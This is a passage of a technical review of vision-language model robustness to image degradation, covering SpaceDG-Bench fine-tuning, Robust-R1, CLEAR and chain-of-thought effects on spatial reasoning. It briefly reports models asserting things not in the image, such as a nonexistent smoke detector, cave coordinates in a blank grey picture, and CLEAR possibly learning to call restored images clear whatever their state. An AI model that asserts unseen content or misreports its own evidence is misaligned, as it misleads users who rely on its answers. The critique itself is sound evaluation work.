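| Clean | 49.1 | 73.1 | – | 73.2 |
| Defocus | 38.4 | 63.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Distortion | 48.5 | 68.3 | 69.9 | 69.2 |
| Motion blur | 40.1 | 64.3 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| Haze | 40.4 | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.8 |
| Water droplets | 44.2 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 67.5 |
| Low light | 36.1 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 59.2 |
| Over-exposure | 45.5 | 67.1 | 66.1 | 70.3 |
| JPEG compression | 44.8 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
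| Low resolution | 41.3 | 64.2 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| Average of nine | 42.1 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 66.1 |

The untrained model's scores here come from the paper's main results. The appendix repeats them under headings in a different order, so the model's low-light score of 36.1 appears there as its water-droplet score.

Without a single degraded image in its training, the model reached 64.8 on degraded images (the appendix text says 64.6). The share of the total gain that clean training achieves is

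(64.8 − 42.1) / (66.1 − 42.1) = 22.7 / 24.0 = 95%

Degraded training images added the last 1.3 points. Training only on clean images widened the drop from 7.0 points to 8.3, and training on degraded images brought it back to 7.1. Measured by the drop, training on degraded images made the model more robust than clean-only training did, but no more robust than it was before fine-tuning.

Even the 1.3 points are somewhat uncertain. If the two trained models' results differ on 15% of the 1,102 questions, the difference between their scores on any one degradation has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The average over nine degradations is only slightly steadier, because each degradation uses the same questions. Training runs with different random seeds can also produce different scores, and Zhou and colleagues give one result for each kind of training. The direction is fairly consistent, since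 the model trained on degraded images did better on seven of the nine degradations. InternVL3.5-8B has no clean-only comparison that could confirm the result.

The degraded training images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score most on over-exposed images, by 3.2 points, followed by defocused images, by 2.4. They did not raise it on hazy or low-resolution images. One possible reason is that some kinds of damage leave more information than others. An over-exposed room still shows most of its furniture, in unusual colours that a model can get used to, whereas a frame reduced to the size of a thumbnail has permanently lost detail. Low light fits this explanation less well. Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on the dark images shows that they still hold a good deal of information that Qwen3-VL-8B could have learned to use, yet the degraded training images added only 0.9 points there.

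Lens distortion unexpectedly hurt both models more after fine-tuning. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by only 0.6 points before fine-tuning, but by 4.8 after training on clean images alone and 4.0 after training on all nine degradations. For InternVL3.5-8B, the drop grew from 1.5 points to 3.3. Training may have replaced the models' rough cues for distance with exact positions in the image, which lens distortion shifts. Higher scores also have more room to fall, but that can't fully explain the larger drops, since the average drop across all nine degradations hardly changed.

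### Degradations the model had not seen

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models trained without a group of degradations "still generalize well to unseen corruptions". They base this on a comparison with the untrained model, and by that measure the gain is impressive, at almost 23 points on degradations left out of training.

The untrained model is the wrong comparison, though, because the clean-only model had not seen those degradations either. The versions with one group left out beat it by an average of

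64.9 − 64.8 = 0.1 points

A model trained on about seven kinds of image degradation handles a new kind about as well as a model trained on none. Nearly all of the extra 1.3 points comes from training on the same kind of degradation that the model is tested on.

The results differ slightly across the four groups. When defocus, distortion and motion blur were left out of training, the model still beat the clean-only version on all three, by 1.1 points on average. When low light and over-exposure were left out, it fell behind by about 0.8 points. Over-exposure is the clearest case of a benefit that doesn't transfer. The model scored 70.3 when its training included over-exposed images and 66.1 when it didn't, one point below the clean-only version. The other differences are too small to support a conclusion.

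The skill of answering SpaceDG's questions transfers to all nine degradations, which matters to a developer who has plenty of clean training data and no renderer. But training on haze and blur gives developers no reason to expect protection against rain or lens flare, neither of which is in SpaceDG.

### Several degradations at once

On the six mixtures of degradations, the trained Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 62.4, up from 37.0:

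| Mixture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Night capture (low light, motion blur, low resolution) | 31.5 | 55.8 |
| Hazy long-range view (haze, low resolution, motion blur) | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Wet-lens motion (water droplets, motion blur, low light) | 32.5 | 55.6 |
| Backlit movement (over-exposure, motion blur) | 44.7 | 68.3 |
| Motion and defocus (motion blur, defocus, low resolution) | 39.8 | 65.7 |
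| Compressed portrait (defocus, JPEG compression) | 37.4 | 63.8 |

Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the training also prepares a model for realistic combinations of degradations. The average gain is 25.4 points, only 1.3 more than the gain on clean images, so most of it probably has the same source as before. The drop from clean images narrowed from 12.1 points to 10.8, which is more encouraging than the result for single degradations, where it didn't narrow at all. Without testing a model fine-tuned only on clean images on the same combinations, it is impossible to tell how much the degraded training images contributed.

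Fine-tuning hardly changed the order of difficulty. Night capture and wet-lens motion, which both include low light, were the two hardest mixtures before training and remained so afterwards, when they scored about 17 points below the clean score.

### Do other spatial tests improve?

To check whether training had improved the model's spatial reasoning in general, Zhou and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks with other questions, MMSI-Bench and MindCube.

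The trained model's score on MMSI-Bench is unclear, because the paper's text gives 30.0 and its table gives 31.3. The model scored 31.1 before training, so on 1,000 questions it later answered either 11 fewer or 2 more correctly. Both differences are well within what chance could produce. After training on almost a million spatial questions, the model was no better at MMSI-Bench and scored only five or six points above guessing.

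Results on MindCube were better, with the score rising from 29.4 to 37.0. This may be real progress, since SpaceDG and MindCube both test whether a model can work out where things are from another viewpoint. But before fine-tuning, the model scored slightly below the 32.35% that guessing gives on the full MindCube test, so some of the 7.6-point gain may come from losing a habit such as favouring one option. SenseNova, which develops a family of spatial models, lists the same 29.4 for the model before fine-tuning under MindCube-Tiny, a smaller version of the test, so Zhou and colleagues probably used that version too.

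Training on a different dataset led to much larger gains on both tests. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SenseNova-SI models score 43.3 on MMSI-Bench and 85.7 on MindCube after training on eight million varied spatial examples. The MindCube score may be partly due to training questions that resemble the test's. Still, it shows that models of this size can improve much more than they did with SpaceDG's training.

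Gains from spatial training often transfer unevenly to other tests. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that, after similar fine-tuning, three models improved their accuracy by 3.2, 6.0 and 23.1 points on the spatial-relation questions of CV-Bench, an independent test. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, the same models gained about 3 points at most, and two gained nothing. A survey, *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), describes an experiment in which training on one part of a spatial dataset helped only with outside tasks of the same type.

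Zhou and colleagues conclude from the two tests that the training does not significantly harm the model's general abilities. This is fair for spatial questions on clean images. But although they call MMSI-Bench and MindCube "general benchmarks", neither tests whether the model can still read a chart or describe a photograph. According to the survey, another spatial training project, SpaRE, did test its models on MMMU, MMBench and HallusionBench, which cover such abilities.

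### How much of the gain needs the images

A model can also raise its score by learning what the answers usually are. *SpaceDG* builds its training and test questions from the same templates and takes all the rooms from one collection, so a model can learn the usual size of the doors and office chairs in that collection and estimate the size of another without using the image.

This has happened on VSI-Bench, as Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions that used VSI-Bench's templates but came from other rooms:

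| | With video | Without video | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Change | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the score with video by 20.4 points, but it raised the score without video by almost as much, so the model got only slightly more out of the video than before. Questions from the same templates share patterns, such as the many counts of "2", that a model can learn without the video.

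Zhou and colleagues argue that their benchmark contains few such shortcuts, because GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL-8B without fine-tuning scored much lower when the images were removed. But that check can't detect shortcuts a model hasn't learned yet. Brown and colleagues gave a text-only model the multiple-choice questions from VSI-Bench and from MMStar, a benchmark whose creators had screened out questions that don't need the image. The model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, so the two seemed similarly free of shortcuts. After training on the text of other questions from the same benchmark, it gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

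What the trained Qwen3-VL-8B would score without images is unknown, and the relative corruption error depends heavily on it:

| No-image score | Visual gain on clean images | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| 33.5, before training | 15.6 | 45% |
| 33.5, if training left it unchanged | 39.7 | 18% |
| 45.0, if it rose by about half as much as the clean score | 28.2 | 25% |
| 55.7, if it rose in the same proportion as on VSI-Bench | 17.5 | 41% |

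In the best case, training cut the share of the visual gain lost to degradation from 45% to 18%. This is a major improvement in robustness, but it isn't visible in the drop, which stayed at 7 points. In the worst case, the share lost to low light would fall only from 83% to 80%.

The mixtures suggest that the no-image score is not much higher than 55.7. The trained model scored 55.6 with wet-lens motion, and unless those images misled it, it would have scored no better without them. If so, images probably add at least 17 or 18 points, slightly more than before training. SpaceDG may also have fewer learnable patterns than VSI-Bench, since the direction of an object in a second view is hard to guess from a template. Zhou and colleagues could measure the no-image score directly by running the trained model on the 1,102 questions without the images.

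Some of the gain may come from a third source, the model adapting to small flaws in SpaceDG's rendered images after earlier training mostly on photographs. That adaptation would raise its scores on SpaceDG-Bench but would not help a robot with a real camera.

### Did the trained models surpass people?

The fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.1 on degraded images, and the human testers scored 59.5. The human average has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the model's 6.6-point lead is too large to be sampling error. People still scored higher on clean images, by 80.4 to 73.2.

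The clean-only model, which was fine-tuned without any degraded images, also beat the human testers, by 5.3 points, so training on degraded images is not the main reason for the lead.

The model's lead over people also varies widely by type of damage. It was 15.2 points with motion blur and 14.5 with over-exposure, and these two account for half of its total lead. With water droplets, people were 1.5 points ahead. These individual comparisons are rough because each human score is based on few questions, and the testers who saw damaged images may simply have been the weaker group.

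The larger problem is that the model had trained on almost a million questions from the same templates, with the right answers attached, while the human testers apparently had no practice. Zhou and colleagues describe no training for them. The model's training would have taught it which reading of an ambiguous question is marked correct, as well as how to interpret the images. One question shows a pillow in one picture and a bed in another and asks which is taller, adding "consider the top of the objects". The stored answer is the pillow, presumably because it lies on the bed and so its top is higher off the floor, but many people would say the bed. Another template asks for the distance to an object's "surface/center point", which for a large sofa could mean two answers half a metre apart.

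This kind of practice helps most on numerical questions, which is where the human testers did worst even on clean images. The testers' scores imply that 23% to 34% of the questions ask for numbers. A lead of 20 to 30 points on those questions would account for the model's 6.6-point overall lead, even if people did just as well on everything else. This explanation is a guess, because the published results do not split the trained model's score by answer format.

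A fairer comparison would give people a practice set with correct answers, show the same people both clean and damaged images (of different rooms), and compare scores on multiple-choice questions separately. The model might well still score higher, at least on dark images, where exact pixel values help it. The present result supports only the claim that a trained 8-billion-parameter model answers SpaceDG's questions about badly damaged images better than people who are new to the task.

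### The authors' reading

Zhou and colleagues present their training results as evidence that exposure to physically realistic degradation can improve spatial understanding on both clean and degraded images. Parts of this claim are well supported. A model trained on SpaceDG answers spatial questions about degraded images far better than the model it started from. Including degraded images in training also did not lower its score on clean images, which was 73.2 against 73.1 for the version trained only on clean ones. A team already planning to fine-tune on rendered scenes may as well include degraded versions, which would likely add a point or two, and perhaps three in over-exposed rooms.

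The paper goes too far in calling training on degraded images "essential for robust real-world spatial intelligence". Its model trained only on clean images comes within 1.3 points of the one trained on degraded images, and no test of the trained models uses photographs with real degradation. The abstract and project page report the large gains but leave the clean-only comparison to the appendix, so a reader who stops early could easily credit the degraded images with all 24 points.

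No other team seems to have repeated the training yet. At the end of May 2026, the first author's page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, listed the test but not the training questions. Outsiders would need those questions to check the result. A useful replication would train both versions several times with different random seeds and test each one with and without images.

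## Whether models gain from naming or repairing the damage

Models fine-tuned on degraded images scored only 1.3 points higher on SpaceDG-Bench than models fine-tuned on clean ones. These models answered directly from the image. Before answering, Robust-R1 writes down what is wrong with the image, while CLEAR generates a cleaner version of it. Both score a few points higher on degraded images than their base models, but much of the gain also appears on clean images.

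### How Robust-R1 learns to describe the damage

In *Robust-R1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. They took 11,000 everyday pictures with questions from an existing collection and degraded the pictures in 16 ways, including motion blur, darkness, compression and graffiti, at random strengths between 0 and 1. They then gave GPT-4o the right answers and had it write a chain of thought (the reasoning steps before an answer) for each picture.

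Training has three stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a quarter of the data teaches the model to write such chains. Each one states the type and strength of the degradation, its effect on the picture, the reasoning that a clean picture would have supported, and a conclusion.
2. A reward for naming the type and strength correctly makes the descriptions more accurate.
3. A second reward matches the length of the chain to the severity of the damage. Tang and colleagues had noticed that another model, Seed-1.5-VL, needed longer chains to stay accurate on worse images.

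The last two stages run together on the remaining data. The naming reward compares every degradation the model names with every one that is really there, and adds up the results:

- if the types match: 1 − |named strength − true strength|
- if they don't: −1

The length reward compares the chain with the one in the training data, which GPT-4o had shortened or lengthened to suit the damage:

length reward = 1 − |length − target length| / target length

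In an invented example, a street photograph has motion blur of strength 0.8, and the question is whether the bus is left or right of the lamp post. In its reasoning chain, the model writes that the picture has motion blur of strength 0.6, which smears upright edges sideways. It infers that the thin grey streak is the post and the large red shape to its left is the bus, so it answers that the bus is on the left. The naming reward is 1 − |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.8. If the chain has 60 words and the target is 80, the length reward is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, and the total is 1.55.

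The program samples several such chains for each picture and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so the total would still be 1.55 if the model had concluded that the bus was on the right. The model therefore learns to answer correctly only from the first stage, or as a side effect of describing the damage better.

The naming reward also has a problem when a picture has several degradations. If there are three and the model names them all correctly, three of the nine pairs match and six don't, which gives 3 − 6 = −3. Naming only one gives 1 − 2 = −1, and naming none gives 0. A model trained on this formula would learn to name no degradations in such pictures. Tang and colleagues report that the reward made the model better at naming both types and strengths, so their program probably counts the pairs differently.

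### What Robust-R1 gained

R-Bench, a test from 2024, pairs degraded pictures with multiple-choice questions, open questions and requests for captions. Averaged over these three tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 48.5 and Robust-R1 scored 50.2. With fine-tuning alone, the score was 48.9, so most of the small gain came with the reward-based training.

The largest improvements were 3.7 points, on multiple-choice questions with medium damage and on those with severe damage. The gain for severe damage probably amounts to about six questions, because all but one of the published scores in that category are consistent with a total of 164 questions. Robust-R1 also beat three models that other researchers had made more robust, mostly against adversarial attacks, but those models were much weaker to begin with. Two of them score below 60 on clean images in MMMB, a general picture test on which the Qwen model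 scores 80.6 without the extra training.

R-Bench has no clean versions of its pictures, so it can't show a drop. For that, Tang and colleagues degraded three other benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B: clean | Full strength | Drop | Robust-R1: clean | Full strength | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMB | 80.60 | 74.50 | 6.10 | 81.41 | 75.35 | 6.06 |
| MMStar | 54.73 | 48.66 | 6.07 | 56.86 | 49.53 | 7.33 |
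| RealWorldQA | 65.22 | 60.65 | 4.57 | 67.71 | 63.26 | 4.45 |

These scores contradict Tang and colleagues' claim that Robust-R1 has a "markedly smaller performance drop compared to all baselines". The drop is practically the same as before training on two of the benchmarks, and larger on MMStar. Gemma3-4B, one of the baselines, lost between 1.9 and 2.6 points on all three, though it started from lower scores. Robust-R1 does slightly better than the model it was trained from on both clean and degraded images.

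Of the four tests, only RealWorldQA deals much with space. It has about 765 questions on spatial relationships and scenes, many photographed from cars. With the damage at full strength, Robust-R1 gained 2.6 points on it, or about 20 questions, but the version without the rewards scored slightly higher, at 63.92. Naming the damage accurately therefore brought no visible benefit on this test. None of the four tests focuses on distances in metres or on how a camera moved.

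The case for describing the damage depends mainly on what happened when Tang and colleagues left parts of the method out. These are the average R-Bench scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.5 |
| Trained without reasoning | 44.7 |
| Reasoning, without the naming reward | 48.8 |
| Reasoning, without the length reward | 49.1 |
| Complete Robust-R1 | 50.2 |

Training without reasoning made the model worse than no training at all, and Tang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning is essential. But nearly three-quarters of that loss came from the captions. Training the model to give bare answers may have made its captions too short, a problem unrelated to blur. The multiple-choice results are better evidence. Accuracy on severely damaged pictures was 57.3% before training, 47.6% after training without reasoning, and 61.0% after training with it.

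This comparison removes the whole chain, so it can't separate the benefit of naming the damage from that of reasoning in general. The naming reward is a more direct test, and it added 1.4 points on top of the length reward. Each version seems to have been trained only once, and another run could easily change a difference of that size.

### CLEAR: generating a clearer picture

Describing blur doesn't restore a missing edge, so *CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Bagel-7B, a model that can generate images as well as answer questions about them. By default, Bagel never uses image generation to help it answer questions, but CLEAR teaches it to do so.

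When CLEAR receives a picture, it first writes a few sentences about its quality. If it rates the quality as too poor, it outputs a marker that starts the generator. The generator begins with random noise and removes it in 30 steps, guided by the model's input and its output so far, to produce a latent, which is a compressed numerical description of an image. CLEAR then reasons again, with both the original picture and the latent available, and answers.

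Hao and colleagues describe three steps of training:

1. They degraded pictures from an existing training collection and checked which questions Bagel still answered correctly. GPT-4.1 wrote short reasoning for those, and reasoning with a generation step for the ones Bagel got wrong. Bagel trained on about 24,000 of these examples. A penalty pushed each generated latent towards that of the clean picture.
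2. They fed the latent directly to the language model. Bagel would normally turn it into pixels and then encode those again, and the fixed programs that do this prevent errors in the answer from correcting the generator.
3. They trained the reasoning and the generator together with rewards, on another 24,000 or so examples. The penalty for departing from the clean picture no longer applied.

The reward in the third step is mostly for the right answer:

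reward = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.10 × format + 0.15 × decision

The decision term is meant to teach the model when to generate. It is +1 for generating and being right, −1 for not generating and being wrong, and 0 otherwise. With a correct format, the totals are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Did not generate | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The term adds 0.15 for generating in both columns, so it is a flat bonus for generating plus slightly more weight on correct answers. The model can't learn from it to tell a bad picture from a good one. Yet CLEAR generated for 5% of mildly degraded pictures and 36% of severely degraded ones. It probably learned this from the first step, where the examples with generation were the ones Bagel had answered wrongly.

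### What CLEAR gained and what it cost

Hao and colleagues tested CLEAR on six benchmarks, with 16 kinds of damage at three strengths. These are the average scores:

| | Clean | Severe damage | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 66.9 | 59.6 | 7.3 |
| CLEAR after the first step | 69.3 | 63.0 | 6.3 |
| CLEAR, complete | 70.3 | 65.0 | 5.3 |

Unlike Robust-R1, CLEAR narrowed the drop in scores from clean to damaged pictures. It gained 5.4 points on damaged pictures and 3.4 on clean ones, a difference of 2.0 points. It helped most with motion blur (7.2 points) and least with graffiti (3.6), which covers part of the picture.

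A version of CLEAR that reasoned only in words scored 59.6 on the damaged pictures, the same as Bagel. To test whether the generated latent mattered, Hao and colleagues replaced only that latent with the latent of the damaged picture. The score fell from 65.0 to 62.1, so a little over half of CLEAR's gain over Bagel depended on the generated latent. However, part of the fall may have occurred because the model had never been given a damaged latent at that point in its reasoning.

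Two of the six benchmarks are largely spatial. On CV-Bench, which includes counting, spatial relations and depth, CLEAR scored 72.3 on severely damaged pictures and Bagel scored 64.8. This 7.5-point gain is the largest on any of the six, but without Bagel's score on clean CV-Bench pictures, we can't tell how much of it comes from robustness to damage. On RealWorldQA the gain was only 2.6 points, but the damage barely lowered CLEAR's score, from 61.4 to 61.1. CLEAR still generated images for 42% of the damaged pictures.

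Each generation takes 5.2 seconds on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. A robot moving at walking pace would cover about 7 metres in that time. With 10 steps instead of 30, generation takes 1.8 seconds and the average score falls from 65.0 to 63.7. Over the whole test, CLEAR took 75% more time on severely damaged images than on mildly damaged ones because it generated more often.

A simpler alternative is to restore the image with a separate program, which raised Bagel's score on R-Bench from 61.6 to 65.1, compared with 67.1 for CLEAR. That is nearly two-thirds of CLEAR's gain, without any training of Bagel. With CLEAR's practice in answering questions, Bagel might have closed the remaining gap. Restoration also looks better here than low-light enhancement did in DarkQA, where DarkIR lowered scores on moderately dark, noisy pictures, but R-Bench mixes many kinds of damage and may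 hide similar failures.

### Could generated detail invent false geometry?

A severely blurred table edge may have been in any of several places, and the generator has to choose one. It could choose the wrong one, and nothing in CLEAR's later training directly prevents this. A sharp edge in the wrong place is more misleading than a blurred one because it looks certain.

The method's rewards add to the risk because, after the first step, none of them depends on whether the generated image is accurate. A latent with a misplaced edge still earns the full reward if the model answers correctly, as it would for most questions about what an object is or which side it is on.

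The generator also runs after the model has processed the question, so a question about a circular smoke detector may influence what it draws on a dark ceiling. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite reported such a detector in one of SpaceDG's dark pictures, although there was none. CLEAR might generate an image of one and then use the image as evidence.

The third feature is that GPT-4.1 had access to the clean picture and the right answer when it wrote the training examples, and was instructed to confirm that the damage had been repaired. CLEAR may therefore have learned to write that the restored picture is clear whether or not it is. In one published trace, it can't read a blurred sign, so it generates a restored image, writes that this is "much clearer" and correctly reads "NO PARKING". In another, it is more careful. After generating a new version of a heavily compressed picture of a laptop, it writes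 that the logo is still too small to tell Dell from HP, and incorrectly guesses Dell when the laptop is an HP.

Hao and colleagues measured the quality of the generated images and found that it improved in the third step. Their three measures are based on how sharp and natural an image looks, not on a comparison with the clean picture, so they would not detect an invented chair leg.

The gains on CV-Bench suggest that false geometry does no great harm on fairly coarse questions. The model also still has the damaged picture, so it can in principle notice a contradiction. The risk for distances is untested. SpaceDG's rendered rooms would suit a test, because every damaged picture has an exact clean counterpart with known depth. Researchers could turn CLEAR's latents into pixels and measure how far the edges had moved. They could also ask about objects that aren't there and count how often one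 appears. For questions with two views, they would need to check that the same cupboard has the same width in both.

### Telling a model about the damage

Robust-R1 and CLEAR both changed the model. Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler approach on SpaceDG-Bench: they added a sentence to the question that named the degradation in the pictures and gave the range of its settings, such as an exposure of 0.003 to 0.005 for low light.

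| Model | Drop without the sentence | Change with it |
|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8.8 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| **Spatial and robot models** | | |
| SpaceDG's fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| ACE-Brain-0-8B | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| SenseNova-SI-InternVL3-8B | 4.6 | −0.3 |
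| RynnBrain-8B | 6.5 | −0.4 |
| VST-7B | 5.7 | −0.5 |

A sentence that correctly named the damage recovered only about 11% of the performance the general models had lost to it. Such information can't help much if a model can't use it, and it is hard to see how a model could use the fact that the exposure was 0.004.

Eight of the 45 individual results for the general models are negative, and the average change on low-resolution pictures was about zero, although Zhou and colleagues write that these models gained on every type of degradation. All five general models use language models from the Qwen family, so they may share a tendency that other models lack.

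The difference between the two groups is small but consistent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that spatial training makes models ignore image quality, but also makes them lose their understanding of it. A more mundane explanation is that these models were trained on questions in a fixed format, and any extra sentence slightly worsens their answers. Adding a false diagnosis, or an irrelevant sentence of the same length, would show which explanation is right. If a false diagnosis helped the general models as much as the true one, they would be responding to something like a general warning to look carefully.

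### Making a model name it first

In a second test, Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite a list of the nine degradations and asked it to describe the damage in a sentence, choose a label, reason briefly and then answer. Its average score on degraded pictures fell from 48.8 to 47.0.

Gemini's labels were mostly right. It recognised low light and water droplets every time, and distortion, motion blur, compression and defocus at least 96% of the time. It recognised over-exposure 86% of the time, low resolution 47% and haze only 20.4%. Zhou and colleagues argue that wrong labels lead to wrong spatial conclusions.

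The numbers make this doubtful as the main explanation. Averaged over the nine types, about 17% of the labels were wrong. If they caused the whole loss, accuracy on those questions must have fallen by

1.8 / 0.17 = 10.6 points

which is about as much as haze itself cost this model. A wrong word would have to do as much harm as the haze. Scores for each type of damage would settle the matter. If low-light pictures, which Gemini always recognised, lost as much as hazy ones, the labels were not to blame.

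In one of the published errors, Gemini identified the damage correctly but still gave the wrong answer. The question asked for the direction of the grid-patterned paper, which depends on how the second camera was turned. On the clean picture, without the reasoning step, Gemini correctly chose south-west. On the over-exposed version, with the reasoning step, it named over-exposure, noted that the paper was high up on the wall, and concluded that it lay to the north-east. It had treated the top of the picture as north, as on a map. Over-exposure wouldn't cause that confusion, so the mistake probably came from putting the problem into words.

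The test can't confirm this, because it has no version in which Gemini reasons without naming the damage. The 1.8 points could come from the naming, the reasoning or the strict output format.

### Reasoning in words on clean pictures

There is independent evidence that the reasoning itself can hurt performance. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks with undegraded pictures. Asking models to think step by step lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 62.7 to 59.7 overall and from 69.0 to 63.1 on RealWorldQA, but gained 1.7 points on 3DSRBench, a test of 3D relations.

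Eight of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had been trained specifically to reason, using rewards. Seven of them scored below the original model answering directly, while the eighth, Vision-G1, beat it by 0.6 points. Six of the eight did better when told not to reason, though by less than 2 points.

In another test, Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain grey one and added the option "cannot determine from the image", which was now the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76% of the time when it answered directly, but only 43% when it reasoned first. The models trained to reason chose it between 6% and 48% of the time. One of them, asked where a cave was in relation to some trees, gave pixel coordinates for a cave entrance in the grey picture and placed it below the trees.

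Some of these failures occurred because models followed their instructions. That model was instructed by default to pick the most relevant option if the answer was unclear, and on one of the 13 benchmarks every model was instructed never to refuse. But instructions don't easily explain the large fall for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was compared with itself. A chain of thought seems to give a model more opportunity to justify a guess, which is a particular risk with pictures that are nearly black.

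Reasoning harmed commercial models less. With it, GPT-4o gained 0.5 points, while GPT-5 lost 0.7 and GPT-5-nano lost 1.2. Kancheti and colleagues suspect that shorter reasoning helps. GPT-5-mini wrote about 350 characters per question, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reason about space more reliably.

### Does training solve the problem?

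Training seems to undo much of the harm that reasoning does, but it doesn't make reasoning a clear advantage. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B also had to reason, six of the eight trained models beat it. Training had made them better at reasoning about pictures, but most only moved back towards the score that the original model got by answering without reasoning first.

On clean RealWorldQA pictures, Robust-R1 scored 2.5 points higher than its starting model, whereas step-by-step prompting lowered the larger Qwen model's score by 6. In CLEAR, the version that reasoned only in words lost 4.5 points on the damaged RealWorldQA pictures, while the complete version gained 2.6. These results suggest that the right training can avoid the loss. They don't show that reasoning caused the gains, because any fine-tuning on questions about pictures might have produced them. Tang and colleagues did test a version of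 Robust-R1 trained without reasoning, but only on R-Bench.

A direct test would train one model in four ways, on the same degraded pictures and spatial questions and with the same reward for right answers:

- to answer directly
- to reason, without mentioning image quality
- to name the true degradation and then reason
- to name a randomly chosen degradation and then reason

If the second version beat the first, trained reasoning would have avoided the problem. If the third beat the second, describing the damage would have a separate benefit. The fourth tests whether the description has to be true. All four would need testing with clean pictures, degraded pictures and no pictures, because a version that improved equally in all three conditions would only have become better at guessing.

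SpaceDG's questions would suit a test of whether models gain from naming or repairing the damage, because the type and settings of every degradation are known. But its test set is too small, because the effects in this field are often no larger than the standard error. Several thousand questions and a few training runs per version would be enough to detect a gain of 2 points.

A quicker experiment, which needs no training, would be to stop Robust-R1 after it has named the damage, change "motion blur" to "darkness", and let it continue. If its answers stayed the same, the diagnosis would not be affecting them. If they got worse, the model would be using the diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis of haze could then lead to wrong answers.
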